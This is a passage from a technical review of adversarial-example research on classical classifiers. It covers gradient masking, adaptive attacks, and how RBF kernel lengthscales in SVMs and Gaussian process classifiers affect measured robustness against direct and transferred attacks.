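- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack has every advantage of a one-step attack, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, even though the white-box attacker knows more.
- Attacks with no limit on the change sometimes fail. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could simply substitute an input from another class.
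- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successful attacks.

Descent from x = 2 in the two-point example shows the last three signs. It fails with any budget, even though 10% of random points within a budget of 2.5 belong to the other class. Tramèr and colleagues observed the second sign. One-step attacks on their ImageNet network produced an error rate of 26.6% when they used the network's own gradients and 36.3% when they were computed on a different network.

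Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of these defences, thermometer encoding, was meant to make networks less linear. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding jumps from one row to the next as the pixel value changes, so it has no useful derivative.

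The encoding's designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by replacing the encoding with a similar continuous function when computing gradients, while still using the encoding to compute the network's output. For the encoding combined with adversarial training, the designers reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Making the function rougher had hidden adversarial examples from one attack but had not moved them further from the original images.

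Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the five signs don't cover every case. Masking can also occur in a fully differentiable network. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a severe example, which it traces to a small convolutional network placed in front of the classifier.

### Testing with adaptive attacks

The main safeguard is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, knowing fully how it works. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting an input as robust only if all of them fail. For example, if two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but zero when both are counted.

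NIST's 2025 guidance also states that defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks, and describes a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty such defences in the peer-reviewed literature. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found severe masking in a classifier that combines predictions from several noisy resolutions of an image. Adaptive attacks reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. An earlier version of the report had a bug that made the changes to the images ten times larger than the defence allowed, so a careless test can also understate robustness.

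*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against using off-the-shelf attack software without validating it. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used libraries returned the last point on the attack's path even if an earlier point had been adversarial. They propose automatic checks for this and five other failures. One check flags an attack whose best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps, since it probably needed more steps. Another runs the attack with no budget limit and flags it if it fails. They caution that passing every check doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

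An attack's smooth progress is not evidence of robustness either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD paths for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves and similarly steady gradient directions, but their accuracy under attack differed substantially. The number of steps before the first misclassification distinguished them better. The experiment covers one small architecture, but the result fits the two-point example, where smooth descent from x = 2 does not reach an adversarial example.

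Even a strong attack's average success rate over a test set is a poor guide to the inputs that are easiest to attack. To find weak points, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use the linear estimate m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁. Here m is the correct class's logit minus the runner-up's, and the subtracted term is the most that an L∞ change of ε could lower m if m were linear. They gave the runner-up's label to the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest estimates, then trained a network adversarially. Among the images for which the network had learned the false label, PGD restored the true one 91% of the time within a budget of 8/255. The ordinary attack success rate was 37%. Part of the gap comes from the method, because a mislabelled image is probably surrounded by correctly labelled images of its true class. The 91% therefore applies to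 deliberately planted weak points, not to typical images.

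## Support vector machines: a narrow kernel stops one attack and not a better one

In a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, the designer sets the lengthscale through γ, so researchers can vary it and repeat the same attack. SVMs with short lengthscales resist plain gradient descent attacks very well, but a better attack removed much or all of that resistance on problems with ten classes.

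### Gradient descent with a pull towards real data

The attack comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013. It starts from a malicious sample and lowers the score by gradient descent in steps of fixed length. If a step goes farther than d_max from the start, the attack projects the sample back to within that distance, as PGD does.

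This descent can end in a flat region far from any training data. If the boundary closes around the malicious class, moving away from the malicious samples is enough to evade detection. If it closes around the legitimate class, the attacker has to get inside, and a search that only moves away from malicious samples may never do so. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that estimates how densely legitimate samples cover the area around x:

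minimise f(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

The sum runs over n legitimate samples the attacker has collected, h is the width of the kernel used for the estimate, and λ sets the term's weight. The term gives the attack a direction to follow even where f is flat. Where plain descent would have worked anyway, the attack takes a less direct path and needs more changes.

Biggio and colleagues tested both versions of the attack, plain descent and descent with a density term, on detectors of malicious PDF files. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file. With 5 to 10 added keywords, plain descent almost always evaded linear SVMs. RBF SVMs were harder to evade, and small neural networks were harder still. Biggio and colleagues attributed the networks' result to flat regions, where the descent stopped after a few steps. Adding the density term made the attack evade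 the RBF SVM with γ = 1 significantly more often, and the improvement was even larger against the networks. These nonlinear classifiers had seemed more secure partly because the search got stuck.

### RBF networks under a one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a related model, a shallow RBF network, which gives a class a high probability only near a learned centre. They used MNIST with ε = 0.25 and compared the RBF network with a linear softmax classifier and a maxout network, which is built from linear pieces.

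| Model | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network's average confidence on unmodified images was 60.6%, so a system that rejected low-confidence inputs would catch most of these attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples" in this limited sense. But the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images, and FGSM is not designed to produce confident mistakes. An attacker who wanted a confident mistake could move the image towards the centre of another class. RBF units also generalise poorly, and the deep RBF networks that resisted the attack had high training error.

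The evidence from stronger attacks is mixed. Han and Rubinstein attacked a 600-unit RBF network with up to 30 steps of gradient descent and succeeded 79.9% of the time. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) used L-BFGS, an optimised attack, against a deep RBF network and an ordinary convolutional one. The attack found adversarial examples for both, but the changes were easy to see for the RBF network and imperceptible for the convolutional one. This is some evidence that the RBF network has a larger robust radius, though it comes from looking at example images.

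### The same attack at different lengthscales

Han and Rubinstein's main experiments attacked RBF SVMs with plain descent and no density term. They trained two-class SVMs on pairs of digits from MNIST, on pairs from USPS (smaller digit images scanned from envelopes), and on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted class within 30 steps. More steps would have raised the success rate but made the changes obvious to a person checking the images.

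The table gives their results for the MNIST digits 3 and 4, with γ converted to a lengthscale. The last column is their predictor of vulnerability.

| γ | Lengthscale ℓ | Accuracy | 3 changed to 4 | 4 changed to 3 | Predictor for 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 3.8 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 96.7% |
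| 0.05 | 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.125 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Shortening the lengthscale from 7.1 to 1 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 5% or less without reducing accuracy. C also fell from 10,000 to 10 in the last row, but this probably matters little. C had much less effect than γ in the paper's experiments, and at such a short lengthscale the weights are usually too small for a limit of 10 to constrain them.

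The drop can be sudden. Success at changing 1s into 2s fell from 90.1% at ℓ = 2.24 to 36.3% at ℓ = 2.0. Success also depends on the direction of the attack. At γ = 0.05, descent turned every 1 into a 2 but only 17.0% of 2s into 1s, although both attacks had to cross the same boundary.

On USPS, the attack's success rate in changing 6 to 7 fell from 92.9% at a lengthscale of ℓ = 7.1 to 8.2% at ℓ = 2.9, while accuracy stayed at 99.7%. Spambase required a far shorter lengthscale. The success rate in making legitimate email look like spam fell from 61.7% at ℓ = 1.6 to 9.9% at ℓ = 0.07. Accuracy at ℓ = 0.07 was 91.4%, down from a peak of 92.9%, which suggests some overfitting.

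Han and Rubinstein repeated part of the MNIST experiment, limiting the change to any pixel to 0.3 and the total change to 39.2 (an average of 0.05 per pixel). The success rate for changing 3 to 4 was then 34.5% at a lengthscale of ℓ = 7.1 and 12.5% at ℓ = 2. Many of the successes at the longer lengthscale in the first experiment had therefore needed large changes, and the advantage of the shorter lengthscale was much smaller than that experiment implied.

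### Why the descent gets stuck

They explain that when the kernel is narrow compared with the gap between support vectors of opposite classes, it decays to almost nothing inside the gap. The attack moves the input away from its own class and into a region where the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way, and the input never gets close enough to the other class for that class's support vectors to affect the gradient.

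Han and Rubinstein work out when the direction flips for two support vectors, x₁ from the input's own class and x₂ from the other, with weights α₁ and α₂. Along a coordinate where both lie on the same side of the input x, at distances s₁ and s₂, the gradient is zero when

γ = (log(α₁s₁) − log(α₂s₂)) / (‖x − x₁‖² − ‖x − x₂‖²)

In the earlier example with training points at 1 and −1, an attack from x = 2 has equal weights, with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3. The formula gives γ = (log 3)/8 ≈ 0.137, a lengthscale of 1.9. Descent from x = 2 goes towards the boundary if the lengthscale is longer than this, and away from it if the lengthscale is shorter. A small change in γ can therefore reverse the direction of an attack, which helps explain the sudden drops.

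The predictor in the table is the percentage of support vectors whose nearest support vector of the opposite class lies within 2/√γ, or 2.83ℓ. At that distance the kernel has fallen to e⁻⁴, or 0.018, so the predictor leaves out support vectors on which the other class has almost no influence. It can be computed without running an attack, and for 3s and 4s it follows the success rate fairly well.

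The predictor is much less reliable for other pairs. When the attack changed USPS 0s to 1s, its success rate fell from 100% to 25.3% as γ rose from 0.001 to 0.01, while the predictor stayed at 100%. For 1s changed to 0s at γ = 0.06, the predictor was 98.3%, but the success rate was 8.0%. Descent seems likely to fail when the predictor is low, but it can also fail when the predictor is high.

### Following the ratio of two scores

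With ten classes, descent on the highest score, f₁, can fail in an additional way, because the runner-up's score f₂ may fall along with it and never overtake it. Han and Rubinstein's alternative follows the gradient of the ratio of the two:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − εₜ∇(f₁(xₜ)/f₂(xₜ))

If both scores are positive, this is the same direction as descent on log f₁ − log f₂, the kind of objective that removed the difficulty in the two-point example. If each score comes almost entirely from one kernel and the offsets are negligible, the attack moves in the direction from the top class's kernel centre to the runner-up's, regardless of the lengthscale.

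On ten-class MNIST with γ = 0.5 (a lengthscale of 1), plain descent succeeded about 24% of the time. The ratio attack succeeded every time on each of five SVMs trained on different data. Han and Rubinstein also tried values of γ from 0.01 to 10 (lengthscales from 7.1 to 0.22), and the ratio attack's success rate was always 100%.

For one of these SVMs, the average L1 change was 17.7 for the images on which plain descent succeeded. The ratio attack succeeded on every image with an average change of 17.8, so the images that had appeared robust were, on average, about as close to an adversarial example as the others. The narrow kernel had no visible advantage even over a linear SVM, which needed an average change of 19.3 under the ratio attack.

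On USPS with γ = 0.5, the ratio attack raised success only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because the second-highest score, f₂, was always negative. The attack works by lowering f₁/f₂, where f₁ is the highest score. When f₂ is negative, the attack still usefully pushes f₂ up, but it also pushes f₁ up, which makes the classifier more certain of the original class. For example, if f₁ = 1 and f₂ = −0.5, raising f₁ to 2 lowers the ratio from −2 to −4. The RBF network also had negative second-highest scores, and there the ratio attack did slightly worse than plain descent, at 74.1% against 79.9%.

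The same problem appeared when they tried to turn other MNIST digits into a 0, whose score was always negative. They doubled the overall success rate by first changing the image into a 6, which always worked, and then changing the 6 into a 0.

### The two-class results

The ratio attack can't be used on a two-class SVM, which has a single score f. The scores for the two classes are f and −f, so their ratio is −1 everywhere and has no gradient to follow. Han and Rubinstein therefore never re-tested their two-class SVMs with this better attack. The low success rates at short lengthscales show only that 30 steps of plain descent often failed, and are not evidence of a larger robust radius.

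An attacker could also have used the density term of Biggio and colleagues, which was designed for two classes and had already helped against an RBF SVM. Another option was to split f into the kernels that favour each class and follow the ratio of the two sums, much like the logarithms in the two-point example. Given the results with ten classes, at least one of these would probably have done better than plain descent.

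Han and Rubinstein themselves write that they "are not suggesting larger γ induces robustness", and in their abstract they refer to robustness "to the attack". Later accounts sometimes drop this qualification. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding as showing that reduced smoothness substantially increases robustness.

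### Advice in the opposite direction

A year earlier, *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) had examined how to choose a kernel and its settings for security. *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) gives the full analysis. Russu recommends a smaller γ, and so a longer lengthscale. Han and Rubinstein measured whether a search succeeds, while Russu tries to limit how far any change of a given size can move the score.

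For a linear classifier with weights w, changing the input can change the score by at most ‖w‖∞ times the L1 size of the input change, or ‖w‖₂ times its L2 size. Training should therefore penalise the largest weight if attackers will change a few features a lot, and the L2 norm if they will change many features a little. Russu shows this on an image of a 9 that the attacker wants classified as an 8. After an L1 attack, the standard SVM, which penalises the L2 norm, gave the image a score of −0.22, so the attack succeeded. The SVM with a penalty on its largest weight still gave it 0.11. After an L2 attack, the standard SVM resisted with a score of 0.21, while the other SVM was evaded with a score of −0.16.

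For kernel machines, Russu derives this limit on the fall in the score when x becomes x′:

Δf ≤ Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) · (1 − exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ))

Here αᵢ includes the sign of the class. Setting p = 2 gives the RBF kernel, and p = 1 gives the Laplacian kernel, which uses the L1 distance. A smaller γ reduces the last factor. The formula also suggests choosing the kernel to match the attacker's norm, and setting a lower C for malicious training samples to shrink their weights.

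The derivation applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which don't obey it, so the limit isn't valid for the RBF kernel. It also treats negative weights like positive ones, so it doesn't account for the fall in the score as x′ approaches legitimate samples. For the Laplacian kernel, a looser limit holds, with |αᵢ| in place of αᵢk(x, xᵢ), and it favours a small γ if the weights stay the same. But the weights usually change with γ, as in the two-point example, where they were much larger at long lengthscales.

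Russu tested the kernel advice on PDF malware, using only Laplacian SVMs. Unequal error penalties and a separate γ for each class each improved detection under attack, and the unequal penalties helped more. The attack started from several points to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum, so it was a better test than a single descent. But Russu didn't compare long and short lengthscales in an RBF SVM, so the results can't settle the disagreement over γ.

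### Later attacks on RBF machines

Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, attack two-class SVMs directly and look for the smallest L2 change r. For an input with a positive score, they solve two conditions together:

2r + μ∇f(x + r) = 0 and f(x + r) = −ε, with μ > 0

The second condition puts the changed input just across the boundary, with ε as small as 0.00001. The first requires r to point directly down the slope of f at that point, as the shortest possible change must. The attack therefore depends on the gradient near the boundary rather than at the original image, where a narrow kernel may make the gradient almost zero.

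The method fooled an RBF SVM on all 366 images in a test with MNIST 0s and 1s. Su and Li also varied γ from 0.00001 to 0.09 for an SVM that separates 1s from 8s, using one image of each digit, and found a change that fooled it at every value. However, a solution to the two conditions may be a local minimum rather than the nearest adversarial example. The attack therefore gets past the two-class limit, but these results don't establish how the robust radius changes with the lengthscale.

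Yadav and colleagues ran the broadest recent test. They used a multi-step attack that adapts its step size, and a black-box attack to check for gradient masking. They chose each model's settings for accuracy on unmodified data. As the allowed perturbation grew, kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks, with gaps of up to 40 percentage points on multi-class tasks and 70 on two-class ones. They also searched for the smallest L∞ change that would fool a model on each of 388 Fashion-MNIST images. The median change was larger for kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel than for an adversarially trained fully connected network.

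This is much better evidence of real robustness than a failed descent, although the size of the changes found gives only an upper bound on the robust radius. It supports the claim that well-tuned kernel machines are more robust than ordinary networks, which is different from the claim that short lengthscales are more robust than long ones. Yadav and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wang that found that Gaussian SVMs were not robust, and they say their own result for the Gaussian kernel depends on proper tuning.

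A proof of robustness would not depend on any particular attack. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) describes a program that encloses all the allowed changed versions of an input in a simpler set and computes which classes the SVM could assign to the points in that set. If only one class is possible, no attack within the budget can succeed, whatever the gradients are. Running such a program on Han and Rubinstein's two-class SVMs could show how many of the images that gradient descent failed to attack were safe from any attack within the budget.

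## The Gaussian process experiment with long and short lengthscales

Han and Rubinstein compared lengthscales under one kind of attack, while Grosse and colleagues tried a wide range. They trained each Gaussian process classifier once with a long lengthscale and once with a short one. The long-lengthscale classifiers did better against optimised attacks, and the short-lengthscale ones did better against large one-step attacks. They computed every attack on a model other than the one being tested, so the results measure how well adversarial examples transfer between models, which is only loosely related to the robust radius.

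### Two classifiers for each task

All the tasks have two classes. Two involve malware and use the datasets Hidost (malicious and harmless files) and Drebin (Android apps). The others cover spam, forged banknotes, two pairs of digits from MNIST, and two pairs from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Grosse and colleagues fixed each classifier's lengthscale in advance, then trained the classifier with an RBF kernel and Laplace's approximation. The table gives accuracy on unmodified data.

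| Task | Training samples | Short ℓ | Accuracy | Long ℓ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost | 500 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 1.9 | 99.6% |
| Drebin | 750 | 0.5 | 94.0% | 1.9 | 94.8% |
| Spam | 500 | 0.3 | 91.7% | 5 | 90.2% |
| Banknotes | 500 | 0.3 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| MNIST 9 or 1 | 500 | 1 | 98.3% | 8 | 99.5% |
| MNIST 3 or 8 | 500 | 1 | 93.4% | 8 | 97.1% |
| SVHN 9 or 1 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.5% | 16 | 87.6% |
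| SVHN 1 or 0 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.7% | 16 | 88.7% |

"Long" and "short" are relative to the task. The long lengthscale for MNIST, 8, is the short one for SVHN, and the ratio of long to short ranges from 2 for SVHN to almost 17 for spam. The long- and short-lengthscale classifiers have close but not always equal accuracies. On 3s and 8s, the short-lengthscale classifier makes more than twice as many mistakes as the long-lengthscale one without any attack.

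In a longer version of the paper, Grosse and colleagues report that every dataset had a range of lengthscales where the classifier was accurate but not at all confident. A very narrow kernel can produce this combination. If every training point is many lengthscales away from the input, all the kernel values are tiny, but the nearest training point's value is still by far the largest. The classifier then behaves much like one that copies the label of the nearest training example.

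### The attacks and the expected result

Grosse and colleagues used FGSM with ε from 0.001 to 0.4, JSMA and related Jacobian-based attacks, and Carlini and Wagner's L0, L2 and L∞ attacks. They computed the adversarial examples on deep neural networks, linear SVMs and a substitute Gaussian process classifier, rather than on the tested classifiers, so that the examples wouldn't depend on either lengthscale. They then counted how many of these examples each tested classifier still assigned to the original class. They left Drebin out of this part of the study.

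Grosse and colleagues expected the long lengthscale to be less vulnerable throughout, since the input to a flatter function must change more to produce the same change in output. The longer version of the paper supports this with the gradient of the kernel, which tends to zero as ℓ grows and, according to Grosse and colleagues, to infinity as ℓ shrinks.

The argument has two gaps. First, a kernel's greatest slope, 0.61/ℓ, grows without limit as ℓ shrinks, but the slope at any fixed distance from the training point goes to zero. Second, and more importantly, the attacker has to change the class, and the change in score needed to do that also depends on the lengthscale. In the example with two training points, the robust radius was 1 at every lengthscale.

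### The results, and a conflict over their sign

Overall, slightly more adversarial examples stayed in their original class with the short lengthscale. Its advantage was clearest against FGSM with ε above 0.01. The long lengthscale did better against optimised attacks such as the L2 attack. Grosse and colleagues plot these differences for each task and attack on an axis from −60 to 40 percentage points, but don't give them in a table.

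The plot is hard to use because its explanation is inconsistent. Grosse and colleagues state in the text that a value above zero favours the short lengthscale, but in the figure's caption, which is the same in the longer version, they state that it favours the long one. A reader who follows the wrong explanation would get every result backwards.

Grosse and colleagues report in both the introduction and conclusion of their conference paper that optimised attacks tend to fool short-lengthscale classifiers and that one-step attacks work better on long-lengthscale ones. The evasion panel of their conference poster agrees. However, the poster's conclusions include the line "A short lengthscale is harder to attack with optimized attacks", and the concluding slide of their conference talk repeats it. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts the evasion panel and the paper. The direction of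 the result therefore seems reasonably secure, but the size of the effect on any one task does not.

### Overshooting and an unsteady boundary

Grosse and colleagues plotted two classifiers for the "two moons" data, a toy problem in which each class forms a crescent in the plane. One classifier's lengthscale was 12 times the other's. The classifier with the long lengthscale was confident even in areas with no training data, while the one with the short lengthscale was confident only close to the crescents.

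A one-step attack with a large ε moves the input well past the surrogate's boundary and often away from all the training data. The long-lengthscale classifier confidently assigns much of that region to the wrong class. In the two-point example, an attack that moves the input from x = 1 to x = −2.2 produces a score of −1.96 at ℓ = 4, but only −0.00001 at ℓ = 0.25.

FGSM can move an image a large L2 distance. If it changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by the full ε, that distance is 28ε. The next table shows the kernel similarity between a training image and its changed version.

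| ε | L2 length of the step | Kernel value at ℓ = 1 | Kernel value at ℓ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 11.2 | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.38 |

At ε = 0.01, the perturbed image is still well within the short-lengthscale kernel's range, but at ε = 0.1 it is almost outside it. This is consistent with the finding that the short lengthscale had an advantage only above ε = 0.01.

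A tiny score doesn't by itself keep the image in its original class, because its sign still decides the prediction. The comparison between two training points xᵢ and xⱼ helps to explain why the sign often survives. After a change δ,

log k(x + δ, xᵢ) − log k(x + δ, xⱼ) = [‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖² + 2δᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ)] / (2ℓ²)

The length of δ has cancelled out, so only the part of δ that points from one training point towards the other affects which of them is nearer. A step computed on another model may point mostly in other directions, so the nearest training image can still belong to the original class after a very large change.

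Optimised attacks stop just past the surrogate's boundary, so whether they fool the target depends on where its boundary runs nearby. With a short lengthscale, the target's boundary bends around individual training points, and a small move can cross it in places where the surrogate's boundary is some distance away. With a long lengthscale, many training points determine each part of the target's boundary, which makes it steadier, and an input that has only just crossed the surrogate's boundary may well remain on the correct side of the target's.

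This account is plausible, but Grosse and colleagues support it with a two-dimensional picture and didn't measure boundaries on the real tasks. The account also doesn't imply that the short-lengthscale boundary is closer to the original images on average.

### Refusing inputs with a score of zero

A Gaussian process score close to zero can mean that the input is unlike anything in the training data. Grosse and colleagues therefore repeated the test with classifiers that refused an input when its score was zero, and counted each refused adversarial example as a success for the defender.

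With a long lengthscale, the refusal option made no difference. With a short one, it helped or had no effect, except in two cases on Hidost, where it did harm. Hidost is highly imbalanced, and without refusal the classifier happened to assign inputs with zero scores to the larger class, which was correct.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a short lengthscale leaves larger areas where the score is zero, while a long lengthscale produces confident predictions there. Two valid MNIST images can be at most 28 apart. At that distance, the kernel value is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for ℓ = 1 but still 0.002 for ℓ = 8. At ℓ = 8, therefore, no image is far enough from the training data for every kernel value to vanish, so the rule rejects almost nothing.

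Refusing unfamiliar inputs as possible attacks can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary data when many legitimate inputs are unfamiliar too. On Drebin, accuracy at the short lengthscale fell from 94% to 54.4% because the classifier refused about 40% of the apps it had classified correctly. Drebin describes each app by many features, each either present or absent. At ℓ = 0.5, two apps that differ in 20 features have a kernel value of e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and adding a number that small to a probability of 0.5 leaves exactly 0.5 in double precision. At ℓ = 1.9, the kernel value for the same two apps is 0.06, and accuracy stayed at 94.8%.

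In the longer version, Grosse and colleagues build a classifier, ParGP, that can refuse to classify an input. It uses only the v nearest training points, and refuses if fewer than m of them have a nonzero kernel value or if the share that agree on a class is below r. For MNIST 9s and 1s, with v = 50 and r = 0.9, ParGP classified correctly or refused more than 97% of the adversarial examples from most attacks. The weakest result was 55%, for examples computed on a linear SVM, the simplest surrogate. ParGP's apparent security therefore depended heavily on which surrogate the attacker used.

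An attacker can also aim for inputs that such rules would accept. *How Wrong Am I?* (2017) studied how adversarial examples affect the uncertainty estimates of Gaussian process models. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) introduced an optimised attack, computed directly on a Gaussian process classifier, that produces wrong predictions with high confidence and low uncertainty. A rule that rejects inputs with a score of zero would accept these examples. Bayesian neural networks, which also provide uncertainty estimates, misclassified them too.

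### A theorem about safe balls

Grosse and colleagues also offer a theorem that they take to show that a fixed guarantee of security conflicts with learning. They start with a classifier that, by construction, cannot be fooled. They assume that every point within some distance ρ of a training point belongs to that training point's class. The classifier assigns an input to class yᵢ if it lies in the ball of radius ρ around xᵢ, and rejects all other inputs. An attacker can get a different class only by moving the input into another ball, where it does belong to that class.

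A Gaussian process with a refusal option can reproduce this classifier, but only if the kernel falls to zero at a finite distance and no input is within that distance of two training points. The matrix K of kernel values between training points is then the identity matrix, and an input near xᵢ gets the score yᵢk(xᵢ, x). Each score depends on at most one training point, so the model doesn't generalise from several points at once.

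According to the theorem, if K is not the identity, the training points jointly influence the score, and the Gaussian process may classify inputs outside all the balls. The proof uses the highest score outside the balls. If that score passes the classification threshold, the model classifies an input there; otherwise, it remains secure for that class. The same argument applies to the other class, using the lowest score.

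In a small example, two training points from the same class lie at −1 and 1, with labels of +1. The RBF kernel has ℓ = 1, and the threshold is 0.8 for both the kernel value and the score. The kernel falls to 0.8 at a distance of 0.67, so the midpoint is outside the balls of that radius around the training points. Its score is still 1.07, so the Gaussian process assigns it to the class. If the training points were 4 apart instead of 2, the midpoint's score would be 0.27 and the model would refuse to classify it.

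But the midpoint in the first case is probably not an adversarial example. It lies between two members of a class and the model assigns it to that class, as a model that has learned should. To be an adversarial example, it would have to belong to the other class, and the theorem has no premise about the true class of points outside the balls. The theorem proves that a model which learns may classify points where the safe classifier would refuse. Concluding that the model is therefore vulnerable requires an extra assumption. Grosse and colleagues conclude in the conference paper that generalisation "enables" attacks, but write more cautiously in a passage of the longer version that it "might".

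The longer version also raises a more serious possibility, that learning could cause errors inside a ball. Several nearby training points from the other class might outweigh the one at the centre and push the boundary into the ball. Grosse and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing but don't prove when it happens.

The theorem doesn't rule out useful guarantees. A classifier could give the same answer everywhere within a known distance of an input and still generalise elsewhere, and Smith and colleagues calculate limits of this kind for trained Gaussian process classifiers. The theorem also doesn't show whether a long or a short lengthscale is safer. The RBF kernel never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic K is not the identity at any lengthscale, and both kinds of classifier count as having learned.

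### Attacks on the training data and the lengthscale

The evasion tests were part of a wider study of attacks on trained classifiers, and the other attacks showed a similar trade-off. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. Grosse and colleagues found that this was generally easier at short lengthscales, where each training point affects only its own surroundings and so leaves a recognisable trace. The two malware tasks were exceptions. A long lengthscale hid the training data better but made the lengthscale itself easier to recover. To estimate it, the attacker trained copies at different lengthscales and looked for the one whose outputs best matched the target's. For SVHN, this gave an estimate of 17.28 against a true value of 16. At short lengthscales, the estimates were mostly inaccurate or impossible to determine.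 In her dissertation, *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?*, Grosse (2020) concludes more generally that changing the curvature "merely changes vulnerability, as opposed to providing security".

### What the transferred attacks leave open

The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion for evasion. Grosse and colleagues never attacked the tested classifiers directly, so they didn't measure how far the nearest adversarial example was at either lengthscale. An optimised attack finds a small change that fools the surrogate. If that change fails on the target, the target may have a larger robust radius, or its boundary may be in a different place. The shape of the surrogate's decision function also affects the result, because some models produce adversarial examples that transfer better than others.

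The attacks differed in size as well as method. FGSM made changes of a fixed size, some of them very large, while Carlini and Wagner's attacks made their changes as small as possible, so the experiment can't separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of distance. Raising κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack would move the input farther past the surrogate's boundary. If the overshooting explanation is correct, the attack should then work better against the long lengthscale, and the long lengthscale's advantage might disappear. Grosse and colleagues didn't report such a test.

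The experiment tested only two lengthscales per task, which is too few to reveal a trend. Han and Rubinstein saw one attack's success rate drop sharply between two nearly equal lengthscales. Comparing two widely spaced values could miss such a drop or make it look gradual. An intermediate lengthscale might also have done better than both.

The training sets were small. With 500 images, the nearest training example is often far away. More images would bring it closer, so a lengthscale of 1 might then leave fewer MNIST scores close to zero. The reported accuracies also seem to vary for unexplained reasons. On SVHN 9s and 1s, the long-lengthscale classifier's accuracy on unmodified data was 87.6% without the refusal option and 83.8% with it, although refusal should hardly matter at that lengthscale. On spam, accuracy at both lengthscales was higher with refusal than without. If a refusal counts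 as an error, adding the option can't raise the same classifier's accuracy on the same test. The figures probably come from separate runs, in which case differences of a few percentage points under attack may mean little.

Yadav and colleagues later got a different result when they varied the lengthscale of kernel machines and attacked each machine directly, using its own gradients. Shorter lengthscales were generally more robust, though less clearly so for the Gaussian kernel, which Grosse and colleagues used. Within the Matérn family, which includes the Gaussian kernel and rougher alternatives, smoother kernels were less robust. A black-box attack showed no sign of gradient masking in these models. This check is helpful but not conclusive for narrow kernels, because the black-box attack estimates gradients from small changes in the input and can also fail where the score is almost flat.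 Even so, the long lengthscale's advantage against transferred optimised attacks is weak evidence that it would resist a direct optimised attack.

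## Smoothness and attacks carried over from another model

Whether a transferred attack succeeds depends on the shapes of the surrogate and the target, and on how well their gradients agree. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the strictest version of this attack, in which the attacker never queries the target.

### The loss that a transferred attack causes

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the effect to first order. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at x, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If the surrogate's loss is nearly linear around x, the best change of L2 size ε points along ĝ:

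δ̂ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

If the target's loss is nearly linear too, this change raises it by

gᵀδ̂ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

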